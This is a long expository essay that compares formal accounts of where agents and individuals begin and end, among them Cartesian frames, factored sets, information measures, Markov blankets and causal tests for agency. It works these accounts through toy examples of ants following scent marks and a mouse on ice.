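To compare two frames over the same worlds, we need a way to translate between them. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆), where the star is D's version of the dot. A *morphism* from C to D is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

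a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every a in A and every f in F. The function g turns each option of C's agent into an option of D's agent. The function h runs the other way and turns each state of D's environment into a state of C's. The equation requires both routes to lead to the same world.

In a morphism from ant 1's frame to the pair's, h has to send the only state of the pair's environment to something that ant 2 does. If h sends it to "ant 2 pulls left", then g sends "ant 1 pulls left" to "both pull left", since the outcome is Left either way. It sends "ant 1 pulls right" to "ant 1 pulls right, ant 2 left", since the outcome is Stuck either way. This morphism fixes ant 2's pull, so ant 1's choice becomes a choice for the pair. Another morphism covers the case where ant 2 pulls right.

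Garrabrant and colleagues give several equivalent definitions of a subagent. In the easiest one to check, C is a subagent of D, written C ◁ D, if for every state e in E there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D and a state f in F such that h(f) = e. Ant 1's environment has two states, and we have just found a morphism for each, so ant 1 is a subagent of the pair.

The pair is not a subagent of ant 1. A morphism from the pair's frame to ant 1's would have to map "both pull left" to an option of ant 1's that gives Left no matter what ant 2 does, and ant 1 has no such option.

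Another definition better explains the name "subagent": a subagent is an agent in a game that determines what a larger agent does. Suppose ant 1 and ant 2 play a game whose outcomes are the four joint pulls. The resulting joint pull is then the pair's move in its own frame. Combining these two steps from ant 1's side gives back ant 1's frame.

The definition covers two different relationships. Ant 1 is a *multiplicative* subagent, because the pair's options are combinations of her options and ant 2's. An *additive* subagent faces the same environment as the larger agent but has fewer options, such as the pair after it has committed never to pull right together. In his post *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, Garrabrant compares the multiplicative kind to a football player in a team and the additive kind to one agent before and after a commitment. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that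 every subagent relation can be split into these two steps. The larger agent first gives up some options, and the subagent is then a multiplicative subagent of the agent that remains.

Frames can also represent overlapping agents, which cannot both be parts of a single division of the world. If there is a third ant and the worlds record all three pulls, ants 1 and 2 together have a frame in which ant 3 is the environment, and ants 2 and 3 together have a frame in which ant 1 is the environment. Ant 2 is a subagent of both teams, but neither team is a subagent of the other, because each can vary a pull that is part of the other's environment. The overlap causes no contradiction because each team has its own table. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an assistant in a company's sales department could be a subagent of that department and of the whole company without being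 a subagent of the finance department.

### A scent mark with options

Suppose that a scent mark on the ground points left or right, and that the two ants either follow it or ignore it and pull against each other. We can call the mark the agent and the ants' obedience the environment:

| | Ants obey | Ants ignore the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Mark points left | Left | Stuck |
| Mark points right | Right | Stuck |

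This is a valid Cartesian frame. The mark can ensure and prevent exactly the same sets as ant 1, and unlike ant 1, it can also observe whether the load is stuck. The mark has no senses, but it meets the definition of observing because its choice makes no difference when the load is stuck. If the ants ignore the mark, the result is Stuck whichever way it points, so the option "point left if the load is stuck, otherwise right" leads to the same worlds as pointing right. Garrabrant notes the same oddity in the meteor example, where the person with the umbrella can "observe" a meteor that prevented her from being born.

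A scent mark doesn't really choose where to point, but a frame can't express that. If the earlier pair of ants, whose load a stone may block, have committed to pulling together, their rows are (Left, Stuck) and (Right, Stuck), the same as the mark's. If either the pair or the mark is an agent and the other is not, the difference must lie in something the table leaves out.

The subagent relation doesn't exclude the mark either. In the original example, with no stone, the pair can produce any of the three worlds, so whichever world another agent's option leads to, the pair has an option that leads there too. Every frame over these three worlds is therefore a subagent of the pair, including the mark's frame and, if we defined one, a frame for the wind. Ant 1 is a subagent of the pair, but this result is much less informative than it first appears.

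More detailed worlds help with this. If each world also records which way the mark points, the pair can no longer produce every world, because the mark's direction is now part of the pair's environment. The mark then stops being a subagent of the pair, while ant 1 remains one. Less detail can have a larger effect. If we record only whether the load moved, the mark's two rows both become (Moved, Stuck). Garrabrant and colleagues treat rows with identical entries as a single option, so the mark has only one option. Ant 1 still has two different rows, (Moved, Stuck) and (Stuck, Moved). Getting rid of the mark doesn't make the coarser description the right one, because somebody who wanted to know where the load went would have no reason to use it.

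The formalism also lets us call either side the agent. Swapping the rows and columns of any frame gives another frame, in which the old environment chooses and the old agent is its surroundings. Swapping the pair's table produces an agent with a single option, which controls nothing and observes everything. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out the same symmetry in the standard model with inputs and outputs, where exchanging the sets of actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

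### Choosing among frames

The theory therefore allows for far more agents than anyone believes exist. Garrabrant would probably not count this as a failure, since he didn't offer the theory as a test for agents. He assumes that an agent can freely choose among its options and works out what follows. Rohin Shah, who summarised the series for the *Alignment Newsletter*, likewise presented it as a way of thinking about agency, not a method for finding agents.

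Garrabrant is also reluctant to call any one frame the correct one. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* he considers a person who can see the weather before deciding whether to take her umbrella. We would normally call "take it" and "leave it" her basic options, and "take it only if it rains" a policy built from them. But we could equally start from "match the rain" and "match the sun" and build "take it" and "leave it" from those. He says the framework favours neither description. In a footnote he also doubts that the world divides into a single "true" set of variables.

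This tolerance is more useful for comparing proposals about where an agent is than for deciding between them. We can write the tables down without first settling the question. But choosing the frame whose agent controls the most would always favour putting everything into the agent. For example, if the agent includes the weather as well as an ant, it controls whether the ant gets wet.

Goals would narrow down which things count as agents, but Cartesian frames don't include them. Garrabrant and colleagues want to ask whether the values of a group's members agree with the values of the group, and how many members with different values a group can have before it stops acting successfully. They also suggest judging groups and individuals by the same standard, such as whether each maximises expected utility. Their framework gives a group options of its own, unlike voting theory, in which a group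 and its members rank the same alternatives. But these questions require utilities, and expected utility also requires probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues leave both to future work, and expect utilities to be easier to add. Even with utilities added, someone would have to decide what the pair of ants values, and could just as easily assign a utility function to the scent mark.

Later writers have mostly used Cartesian frames or reached similar conclusions. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) models an optimiser with Cartesian frames because they separate agent from environment while still placing the agent in the world. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries. It uses a broader notion of a frame and leaves the precise mathematical construction of that notion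 to further research.

### Finite factored sets

By the end of 2020, Garrabrant was dissatisfied with his Cartesian frames. He explained in an interview, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (Filan, 2021), that a frame assumes we can vary the agent's option and the environment's state independently. He wanted to derive that independence from something more basic, which led him to write *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021).

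A partition divides a set into parts that don't overlap. We can think of each partition as a question and its parts as the possible answers. A *factorisation* of a set is a collection of these questions for which every combination of answers picks out exactly one member of the set. A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorisations, and the questions in that factorisation are its factors.

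The questions "Which way does ant 1 pull?" and "Which way does ant 2 pull?" factorise the four combinations of pulls. So do "Which way does ant 1 pull?" and "Do the ants agree?", since if we know that ant 1 pulls left and that the ants agree, we know that both pull left. In the first factorisation, each ant's pull is basic, and whether they agree follows from the pulls. In the second, ant 1's pull and whether the ants agree are basic, and ant 2's pull follows from them.

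The choice of factors also determines an order in time. Garrabrant counts one question as no later than another if the second depends on every factor that the first depends on. In the first factorisation, ant 2's pull comes before the fact of agreement, because agreement depends on both ants' pulls. The second factorisation reverses this order.

Subagents can also be defined here in terms of information. Garrabrant told Filan that he would call C a subagent of D if D "screens off" C from the world. Once we know what D does, we learn nothing more about the part of the world we care about by also learning what C does. For example, if we know the ants' joint pull, we learn nothing new about the load from ant 1's pull. Filan objected that C and the world play interchangeable roles in this definition and that surely not every variable should count as an agent, and he asked whether restricting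 what counts would help. Garrabrant answered that part of his aim was to avoid having to make that choice, and that he felt more confused about how to define an agent than he had before developing factored sets. Under this definition, any two variables combine into a "superagent", so the scent mark can be part of an agent at least as easily as it could in the tables.

Unlike the tables, factored sets let data count against a description, because a factorisation treats its factors as independent sources of variation. Suppose that ant 2 pulls left 70% of the time, whatever ant 1 does. The ants then agree 70% of the time when ant 1 pulls left and 30% of the time when she pulls right. Agreement therefore depends on ant 1's pull, so the data fit the first factorisation, into the two ants' pulls, but not the second, into ant 1's pull and agreement. This gives us a reason to treat the two pulls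 as the basic variables. But if ant 2 pulls each way half the time, the ants agree half the time whatever ant 1 does, and both factorisations fit the data equally well.

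## Finding boundaries with information measures and Markov blankets

If data can count against one way of dividing the world, we might also use data to find the right division. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) imagine visitors to another planet trying to identify individuals there without knowing what kind of life to expect. The visitors can take measurements over time and look for parts of the world that carry information from their past into their future. They can't rely on cell membranes, because a membrane may be only one way of holding an individual together.

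This proposal doesn't favour organisms. It allows individuals to exist inside other individuals, and some things to be more individual than others. Krakauer and colleagues had ant colonies and viruses in mind, among other cases. Most worker ants never reproduce, and a virus can't copy itself without a host cell, but colonies and viruses both persist and adapt. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues later gave formulas for the idea in *The information theory of individuality* (2020). The formulas are meant to identify individuals, and being an individual is only the first of the three conditions for agency.

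### Measuring what a system carries forward

The formulas use *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values of X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. *Mutual information* is the number of bits that one variable tells us about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once we know Y. I(X; Y | Z) is how much learning Y reduces our uncertainty about X when we already know Z.

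Krakauer and colleagues divide the measured variables into a system S and an environment E. Let S' be the system's next state. We can split up what S and E together tell us about S' in two ways:

I(S'; S, E) = I(S'; S) + I(S'; E | S)

I(S'; S, E) = I(S'; E) + I(S'; S | E)

Three of these terms matter here:

- A* = I(S'; S) is *autonomy*, or how much the system's present state tells us about its next state.
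- nC = I(S'; E | S) is *non-closure*, or how much the environment adds once we know the system's present state.
- A = I(S'; S | E) is a second kind of autonomy, or how much the system's present state adds once we know the environment.

Information that the system and the environment both carry counts as the system's in A* and as the environment's in A.

Suppose a path forks, and one branch has a scent mark. Let X be the branch an ant is on, and M the branch with the mark. At each step the ant moves to the marked branch, and the mark moves to the branch she was on before. (No real ant is this simple.) So

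X' = M and M' = X

Suppose also that X and M start out independent, with each branch equally likely. If the system is the ant alone, her present branch gives no information about her next one, so A* is 0. The mark fully determines where she will go, so nC is 1 bit. If the system includes the mark, it has four equally likely states, and each one determines the next, so A* is 2 bits. Nothing relevant is left outside, so nC is 0. These numbers support the view that the individual is a loop through the ant and the ground.

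But suppose the ant and the mark start on the same branch. The ant then never leaves it. We can predict her next branch from her present one, so the ant alone has an A* of 1 bit and an nC of 0, and she looks self-contained. Yet if somebody resets the mark to the other branch, she goes there on the next step. The mark controls her exactly as before, and only the starting arrangement has changed.

### Three forms of individuality

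Krakauer and colleagues connect the three measures with three forms of individuality. To explain the forms, they divide the information about S' into four kinds. Some of it is unique to the system, some is unique to the environment, and some is shared, meaning that we could get it from either. The rest is complementary, meaning that we need to know both. Then

A* = shared + unique to the system

A = complementary + unique to the system

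nC = complementary + unique to the environment

A* measures *organismal* individuality. A well-adapted organism shares information with its surroundings, through evolution or learning, and also has information of its own. A measures *colonial* individuality. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of microbes, which share little information with their surroundings and regulate themselves through constant interaction with them. The term "colonial" is misleading, since an ant colony could have any of the three forms. nC measures *environmentally determined* individuality, as when temperature differences in a fluid produce a vortex.

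The ant can illustrate all four kinds of information if we vary her rule. These are the values for the ant alone, over the first step:

| What the ant does | How ant and mark start | A* | A | nC | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the marked branch | Independent | 0 | 0 | 1 | Unique to the environment |
| Goes to the marked branch | On the same branch | 1 | 0 | 0 | Shared |
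| Stays on her own branch | Independent | 1 | 1 | 0 | Unique to the system |
| Stays on her own branch | On the same branch | 1 | 0 | 0 | Shared |
| Switches branch if the mark is on the right, otherwise stays | Independent | 0 | 1 | 1 | Complementary |

Krakauer and colleagues note that theorists still dispute how to calculate the four kinds in general, but simple cases like these are clear.

They also try out their measures on a small model in which S and E each take the value +1 or −1. The probability that S' is +1 is

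1 / (1 + e^(−2(δ + αS + βE + γSE)))

where δ is a constant bias, α is the influence of the system's own state, β is the influence of the environment, and γ is the influence of the two in combination. As γ grows, organismal individuality fades unless α is large, while colonial individuality appears even where α and β are small.

Krakauer and colleagues also vary the environment. When it is random, a large β gives a high nC, as expected for a system driven by its environment. More surprisingly, when the environment tends to stay as it is, a large β can give a high A* and a low nC. They take this to mean that the system has adapted and internalized the environment's information. But a thermometer in a room that warms and cools slowly would give the same result. Its current reading is a good predictor of its reading a minute later, although the first does not cause the second.

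### Adding interventions

Bourrat (2024) makes this criticism in general terms in *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality*. An environment that affects a system at every step can make the system's states resemble one another without any of them causing the next. Bourrat thinks a system propagates information only if its earlier state helps to cause its later one, and calls something that its surroundings passively rebuild at each step "merely a reconstructed entity".

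Bourrat also rejects nC as a measure of individuality, because it describes how the environment affects the system. A low nC doesn't show that something is an individual either, since a system can be insensitive to its environment even when its current state predicts its future state poorly.

Bourrat's replacement for A* is

Â = I(S'; do(S))

where do(S) means that we set S from outside, without changing anything else that affects S', instead of waiting to see what value it takes. The result depends on how often we choose each value of S, so let us choose both branches equally often. If an ant always goes to the marked branch, moving her makes no difference to where she is next. Her Â is 0 even when she and the mark start together. If she always stays on her own branch, moving her makes all the difference, and her Â is 1 bit. When ant and mark start together, these two ants produce exactly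 the same record, so we could never tell them apart by observation. The ant and mark taken together have an Â of 2 bits.

Bourrat says that in the model of Krakauer and colleagues, A already equals Â, because taking the environment into account removes it as a common cause. This doesn't seem right. For the ant that stays on her own branch, where her mark also starts, Â is 1 bit but A is 0, because her branch never varies while the mark stays fixed and the record therefore contains nothing to compare. For the ant that sometimes switches, A is 1 bit, but if the mark is random, she is equally likely to end up on either branch wherever we put her, so Â is 0. Bourrat is right that we need a causal measure, but we can't always calculate one from a record.

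The results also depend on the length of a step. The ant that goes to the marked branch is back on her original branch after two steps, because X'' = M' = X. If we had recorded only every second step, the ant alone would have an A* and an Â of 1 bit and an nC of 0, as if she didn't need the mark, even though her influence on her own future runs through the ground during the step we left out. Bourrat discusses a similar case and advises against holding fixed any part of the environment through which a system affects its own future, since that would remove some of the effect we want to measure. This is sensible for testing whether the ant influences her own future, but to test whether the mark is part of the individual, we also have to interfere with the mark during the unrecorded step.

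### How far to extend the system

These measures don't tell us where to stop adding things to a system. Krakauer and colleagues prove that adding a part D changes A* by

I(D'; S | S') + I(S', D'; D | S)

Neither term can be negative, so A* can only rise or stay the same. When we added the mark to the ant, each term was 1 bit. Now suppose somebody tossed a coin and left it beside the path. The coin has nothing to do with the ant, but we can predict its next state from its present one, so adding it raises A* from 2 bits to 3. We could keep adding coins, and everything else that lasts, until the system was the whole world.

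Krakauer and colleagues recognise that A* can't fix a precise boundary, and suggest penalising size. Adding the mark to the ant gains 2 bits and adding the coin gains 1, so with a penalty of 1.5 bits per variable we would add only the mark, and with a penalty of half a bit we would add both. They don't say how large the penalty should be. Non-closure can at least go up as well as down when we enlarge the system. Enlarging it turns some outside influences into inside ones, but may also bring in a part that the rest of the world affects strongly.

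Bourrat faces the problem of size when asking how a group of individuals becomes a new individual, as when single cells evolved into many-celled organisms. Bourrat proposes that the group's Â divided by its entropy should be at least as high as the same ratio for its members before the transition. The group's Â should also vary little when we change its environment, since some groups hold together at first only because of their surroundings.

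Dividing by entropy prevents a larger system from scoring higher just because it has more possible states. But it doesn't exclude the coin, since the ratio is 1 both for the ant and mark (2/2) and for the ant, mark and coin (3/3). Bourrat concedes that Â can't distinguish a whole individual from part of one, such as a tissue, and tentatively suggests that individuals exist only at the coarsest level of description where Â is greatest. That might exclude tissues, but it would make the coin problem worse by favoring the larger system that includes the coin.

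### Following individuals through time

Entropy is calculated from probabilities, which require a range of possible histories. In the preprint *Individuality from information and intervention* (November 2026), Doubrovinski tries to find individuals in a single history of a cellular automaton. To do this, Doubrovinski replaces entropy with the length in bits of the shortest program that can produce a given output.

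A *lineage* is a series of regions, one for each time step, that meets three conditions. First, we can compute the contents of each region from those of the region before or after it with at most k extra bits. Second, if we change an earlier region, we can usually work out the change from a later one, again with at most k extra bits. Third, a short program can locate the later region. Without this third condition, we could pick out scattered cells that each happened to carry some of the information and call them a descendant.

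At a given time, two lineages belong to the same individual if changes to one can pass into the other, then or later. This criterion can tell exact copies apart, which comparing their contents cannot do. If we damage one copy and the other is unaffected, they are two individuals. By this standard, Janzen's scattered dandelions are separate individuals, and so are the psychological twins in the prisoner's dilemma, even if they share a decision procedure.

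Doubrovinski gives two pairs of automata to show why the definition needs both information and interventions. The first pair have identical histories, in which two copies of a pattern sit some distance apart. In one automaton, changes to the first copy never leave it. In the other, an empty second layer would carry some of the changes to the second copy. The two ants with the same record present the same difficulty. In the second pair, interventions make a difference in the same places, but one automaton carries a change forward intact and the other reduces it to a single bit for each cell. Knowing only that a change had some effect would not distinguish them.

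The main example is the *parity rule*, under which a cell is on if an odd number of its four neighbours were on one step earlier. We start with any pattern in a square q cells wide. Four windows of the same size then move outwards, one in each direction, at one cell per step. We can always reconstruct the original pattern from any one of them, and if the number of steps is a power of two and at least q, each window contains an exact copy. Since changes also spread by at most one cell per step, no change we make to one window after q steps can reach another. Doubrovinski proves that there is one individual at the start and four from step q onwards, for every threshold k between a constant and roughly q². For a large enough square, the split therefore doesn't depend on choosing k precisely.

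This count applies to the four moving windows, which Doubrovinski specified in advance. If the definitions must also select the lineages, the count of four is only a conjecture, though there is a proof that all the descendant regions lie at the four fronts after certain large numbers of steps. This proof requires each region to be connected. Otherwise, half of the eastern window together with half of the western one would also qualify, since we can reconstruct the original from those two halves. Doubrovinski also states that an AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, formulated the definitions, proved the results and wrote the text, so independent checks of the proofs would be useful.

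Even if all the proofs are correct, the theorem covers every starting pattern, including an empty square, which also divides into four "individuals" because the lineages follow the routes that changes would take, whether or not anything is there. Doubrovinski therefore adds a test of *autonomy*, which a region passes if changes inside it reach a later region in full while changes to the cells just around it hardly reach that later region. Under the parity rule, the test gives the same result for the original square as for any other square of the same size. Doubrovinski thinks it could select particular regions in an automaton with self-repairing membranes, but nobody has yet built one for which this is proved.

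### Markov blankets

Doubrovinski compares autonomy to a *Markov blanket*, an idea the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988. A variable's Markov blanket is the smallest set of other variables that, once we know them, makes everything else irrelevant to estimating it. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat may cause movement in the house, and movement or a power surge may set off the alarm. A neighbour called John phones if he hears the alarm, but he has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it is silent. The alarm and the tinnitus are the Markov blanket of John's call, because if we know whether the alarm rang and how bad his tinnitus is, learning that there was a burglar doesn't change our estimate of whether he will phone.

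In a network like this, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The power surge is in movement's blanket for the last reason. Once we know that the alarm rang, learning of the surge makes movement less likely. Every variable in the network has a blanket, so having one doesn't make something an individual, let alone an agent.

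The neuroscientist Karl Friston adapted blankets to organisms. He sorts the states of the world into four sets. *Internal* states (μ) are inside the system and *external* states (φ) are outside it. The blanket between them consists of *sensory* states (s), which external states influence, and *active* states (a), which usually influence external states. For an animal, the sensory states might be those of its eyes and ears, and the active states those of its muscles. The blanket condition is

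p(μ, φ | s, a) = p(μ | s, a) p(φ | s, a)

Inside and outside can affect each other only through the blanket. Once we know the blanket states, we learn nothing more about the inside from the outside, or about the outside from the inside. The condition treats μ and φ alike, so we could call the rest of the world the inside, much as we could swap the agent and environment of a Cartesian frame.

### The free energy principle

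Friston's *free energy principle* is meant to explain what living things, and self-organising systems more generally, do with their blankets. It holds that they must minimise a quantity called variational free energy in order to keep up the exchanges with their surroundings that they need. If y is an observation, x is its hidden cause and q(x) is the system's guess about that cause, the free energy is

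F = Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x, y)]

where p(x, y) comes from the system's model of how causes and observations go together.

Suppose that half of all watermelons are ripe, and that 90% of ripe ones and 10% of unripe ones sound resonant when knocked. Someone knocks on a melon and hears a resonant sound. If she still thinks the chance that it is ripe is 50%, F is about 1.20. If she revises this to 90%, F falls to about 0.69, the lowest value she can reach by changing her guess. F is never less than −ln p(y), which measures how surprising the observation is, and here p(y) is 0.5. To lower F further, she would have to change what she observes. Friston therefore treats perception as improving the guess and action as bringing about observations that the model makes likely. For example, a lizard that is colder than its model predicts can move into the sun.

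In his 2013 paper *Life as we know it*, Friston simulated how Markov blankets might form. Particles move through a thick fluid under short-range forces, and a third of them cannot affect the others electrochemically. At the end of the run, Friston recorded which particles affected which electrochemically and chose the eight most densely connected ones as internal states. He then identified their blanket, which consisted of their direct causes, their direct effects and the other causes of those effects. The blanket particles formed a shell around the internal ones, rather like a cell membrane.

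Bruineberg and colleagues find the shell unsurprising, because when forces are short-range, the particles that directly affect a clump tend to lie next to it. They also point out that Friston selected the eight internal particles before looking for a blanket, and that he left the Newtonian forces out of his record without explaining why. The record also depended heavily on the threshold he chose for counting two particles as connected. So the procedure finds a boundary around a core that somebody has already chosen, but we wanted help choosing the core.

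### Blankets inside blankets

In 2018, Michael Kirchhoff, Friston and others argued that living systems consist of Markov blankets within Markov blankets. A membrane separates a cell's chemistry from its surroundings. If we then treat each cell, with its membrane, as a single unit, some cells may form a blanket around others, as the cells of an animal's skin and sense organs do around its internal organs. We can repeat this step with a group of animals. Other writers have applied blankets to societies and the climate, and Ramstead, Badcock and Friston suggested in 2018 that some nodes of the World Wide Web could be the blanket of a province.

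For a rock ant colony, the workers that go outside might be the blanket, and the workers that stay with the brood might be internal. But this works only if the outside world affects the inner workers through the outer ones alone, which we can check. If cold also reaches the brood through the nest wall, the condition fails until we add the wall's temperature to the blanket. The larger blanket then includes part of the nest, which would suit someone who thinks the colony's boundary includes its nest. A stack of blankets also assumes that the agents are nested, so a single stack can't hold both the ward and the choir that share a nurse.

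### Is the blanket in the world or in the model?

Bruineberg and colleagues think that much of this literature confuses a modelling device with a physical boundary. They call Pearl's original concept a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed boundary between an organism and its world a "Friston blanket". They compare a Pearl blanket to a contour line, which helps us read a map but isn't found on the mountain. In one of their examples, Allen and Friston first write that a boundary can be described as a Markov blanket, and on the next page that a system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket". Jakob Hohwy even says that the agent disappears if its blanket breaks down. Andy Clark says only that finding a blanket indicates some kind of boundary, which may move over time and need not be the only one.

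Pearl defined blankets for causal networks without loops, whereas an organism and its environment continually affect each other. Bruineberg and colleagues object that writers extended blankets from the first case to the second without formal justification. They don't rule out a defence of Friston blankets, but say it would need its own philosophical premises and couldn't rely on the success of the mathematics for its credibility.

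Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the danger of sliding from a useful description to a claim about what exists, but reply that a continuum of views lies between the two. Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, defend a realist reading. Other commentators were more critical of blankets. According to *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022), Friston blankets would not achieve what their supporters want even if we accepted them.

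The realists have a point, because a blanket can reflect a fact about the world. Given the alarm and the tinnitus, John's call is independent of the burglar, regardless of who draws the diagram. But this fact concerns the variables we chose, and it doesn't make the alarm a physical boundary around John. A cell membrane is both a blanket and a physical boundary, which probably makes it easy to forget that these are different properties. Bruineberg and colleagues seem right that the mathematics alone can't establish that a blanket is a physical boundary.

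Blankets also have the same weakness as A*. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) criticises loose definitions of blankets for hiding the difference between observing and intervening, and locates the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". When the ant and the mark start on the same branch, knowing the ant's present branch makes the mark irrelevant to predicting her next one. Her present branch therefore seems to shield her future from the mark in the recorded data, but moving it would show that her next branch still depends on the mark.

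### Finding blankets in data

Friston's simulation also stopped at a single moment, but living things exchange matter with their environment. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) presents an algorithm for finding blankets that move. It takes fairly detailed measurements over time, such as the positions of many particles, and labels each measured part as internal, boundary or environment. The labels can change, but a part can't go directly from internal to environment, and the chance that its label changes depends only on the state of the boundary. The algorithm also looks for a small number of large-scale variables that summarise each region's behaviour, and it can sort objects into types by how their boundaries behave.

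This improves on a fixed list of particles, because a flame could keep its boundary while its gas is continually replaced, and so could a colony whose workers die and hatch. The algorithm doesn't require anyone to select eight internal particles first, but someone still has to decide what to measure. If nobody records the scent marks, the algorithm can't put them inside the colony, and it might treat ants that coordinate through the marks as if they coordinated directly. It also works from observations, so it can't by itself settle questions like the one about the ant and the mark.

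### Agents or things that last

The algorithm's title describes it as discovering large-scale physics, which seems accurate. A flame has a boundary and lasts for a while, but few people would call it an agent. Some supporters of the free energy principle call anything with a Markov blanket at least a rudimentary agent. Kirchhoff and colleagues say we can think of any such system as optimising the evidence for its own existence.

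If so, everything with a blanket would have a norm, but the norm may be too easy to satisfy. Barandiaran and colleagues held that Parkinson's tremors are not subject to any norm. But if we build the model of a person with tremors from the states that person is usually in, the model will predict frequent tremors, and they will count as successes because they produce little surprise. If we used a model of a healthy person instead, the tremors would count as failures. But the norm would then come from our choice of model, and we would need a further reason to say that it belongs to the person. Proponents of organisational closure look for that reason in how an organism's parts maintain one another.

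The information measures have no norm. The ant and mark together have the highest possible A* for their four states, and their nC is 0, but they only exchange branches forever. They don't spend more time on the left if there is food there, and they don't follow the food if we move it. Krakauer and colleagues themselves say that a system with no sensitivity to its environment is not really adaptive.

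Suppose we improve the ant so that she goes to whichever branch has food, and suppose the food moves unpredictably. Knowing the food's position now helps us predict her next branch better than we could from the ant and the mark alone, so nC rises. It would rise by the same amount if a gust of wind blew her at random onto one branch or the other. To tell these cases apart, we would have to ask whether she would still reach the food if something got in her way, which is closer to what causal tests for goals do.

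## Finding agents by intervention, and whether the answer depends on the observer

An ant may be on a branch because the wind blew her there or because she was searching for food. To find out which, we can change what her movements lead to and see whether she starts to move differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

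### From experiments to agents

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. D is the direction it chooses, X is the square where it ends up, and U is 1 if it gets some cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

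0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.3.

D, X and U are *object-level variables*. Each also has a *mechanism variable*, which describes how it depends on the object-level variables that affect it. The mechanism of X is p, the mechanism of U is q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. If we put the mouse on the ice many times, we can intervene on X by carrying the mouse to the right-hand square in one trial, or on X's mechanism by making the ice more slippery in every trial, so that the mouse can learn about the change.

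The method then has three steps:

1. Hold all the variables fixed except two, change one of those two, and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow. Do this for every pair, including the mechanisms. If we lower q to 0.1, the mouse learns to go left, so there is an arrow from U's mechanism to D's. If we lower p to 0.25 instead, it also learns to go left, so there is an arrow from X's mechanism to D's.
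2. Find the *terminal* arrows between mechanisms. An arrow from W's mechanism to V's is terminal if V's mechanism still responds when W no longer affects anything else, but stops responding when V no longer affects anything else. If we make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to care about the ice, so the arrow from X's mechanism is not terminal. The arrow from U's mechanism is terminal, because the mouse ignores the cheese's location only when its own choice makes no difference.
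3. Label V a decision and W a utility whenever a terminal arrow runs from W's mechanism to V's. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The mouse's direction is therefore a decision, its position is only a means to the cheese, and getting the cheese is its utility. Kenton and colleagues prove that these labels are correct if certain assumptions hold.

### Moving a colony's food

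We can apply the method to an imaginary ant colony, simpler than any real one. The path from the nest forks, and one branch leads to food. Each ant takes the branch with the stronger scent mark, or picks one at random if neither is stronger. If she finds food, she marks her branch on the way home. The marks soon fade. We clean the fork before each trial and wait for the traffic to settle.

Let T be the branch that carries the most ants and F the amount of food the colony collects. The traffic settles on the left branch when the food is there and on the right branch when we move the food there, so T's mechanism responds to F's. To check that the arrow is terminal, we put equal amounts of food on both branches, so that F no longer depends on T. The traffic then settles on each branch in about half of the trials, however much food we put out. The arrow is therefore terminal, so T is a decision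 with F as its utility, and the colony passes the test.

For a single ant, let M be the marked branch, A the branch she takes, and F whether she finds food. Moving the food doesn't change her rule. She still follows the mark, which is now on the other branch, so A is not a decision. M's mechanism does respond to the food, but it would respond even if she ignored the mark, because the other ants would still mark the branch with food. So M is not a decision either, and this model contains no agent.

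But suppose we leave out the mark and keep only A and F. A's mechanism is then only how often the ant takes each branch, and this changes when the food moves. If both branches have food, she takes each half the time, whatever the amount. The test now labels A as a decision, which makes the ant an agent, although her rule has not changed.

| Variables in the model | What changes when the food moves | What the test finds |
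|---|---|---|
| Colony's traffic, food collected | The traffic | The colony is an agent |
| Mark, ant's branch, food found | The mark, but not the ant's rule | No agent |
| Ant's branch, food found | How often she takes each branch | The ant is an agent |

Kenton and colleagues describe a similar case, in which someone draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a thermometer is made from it, and its readings are correct or incorrect. In a model with all three variables, the blueprint is a decision. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes a decision, made to get correct readings.

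The colony passed only because we hid the marks, but we hid something in the mouse as well. If we added a variable for the state of the mouse's brain, the rule that turns brain states into movements might stay fixed while the brain states changed, and the mouse could fail the test just as the ant did. A system seems to pass only when the model keeps whatever carries its adaptation, such as the mouse's brain or the colony's marks on the ground, inside the decision's mechanism.

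### What the test assumes

The proof assumes that agents choose the best available option after every intervention, and don't switch between equally good options for no reason. It also assumes that only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects, and that the experimenter can impose any relation between a variable and its causes. Real colonies will not meet these conditions exactly. The test can still identify their decisions under weaker conditions, but it may also mislabel other things as decisions.

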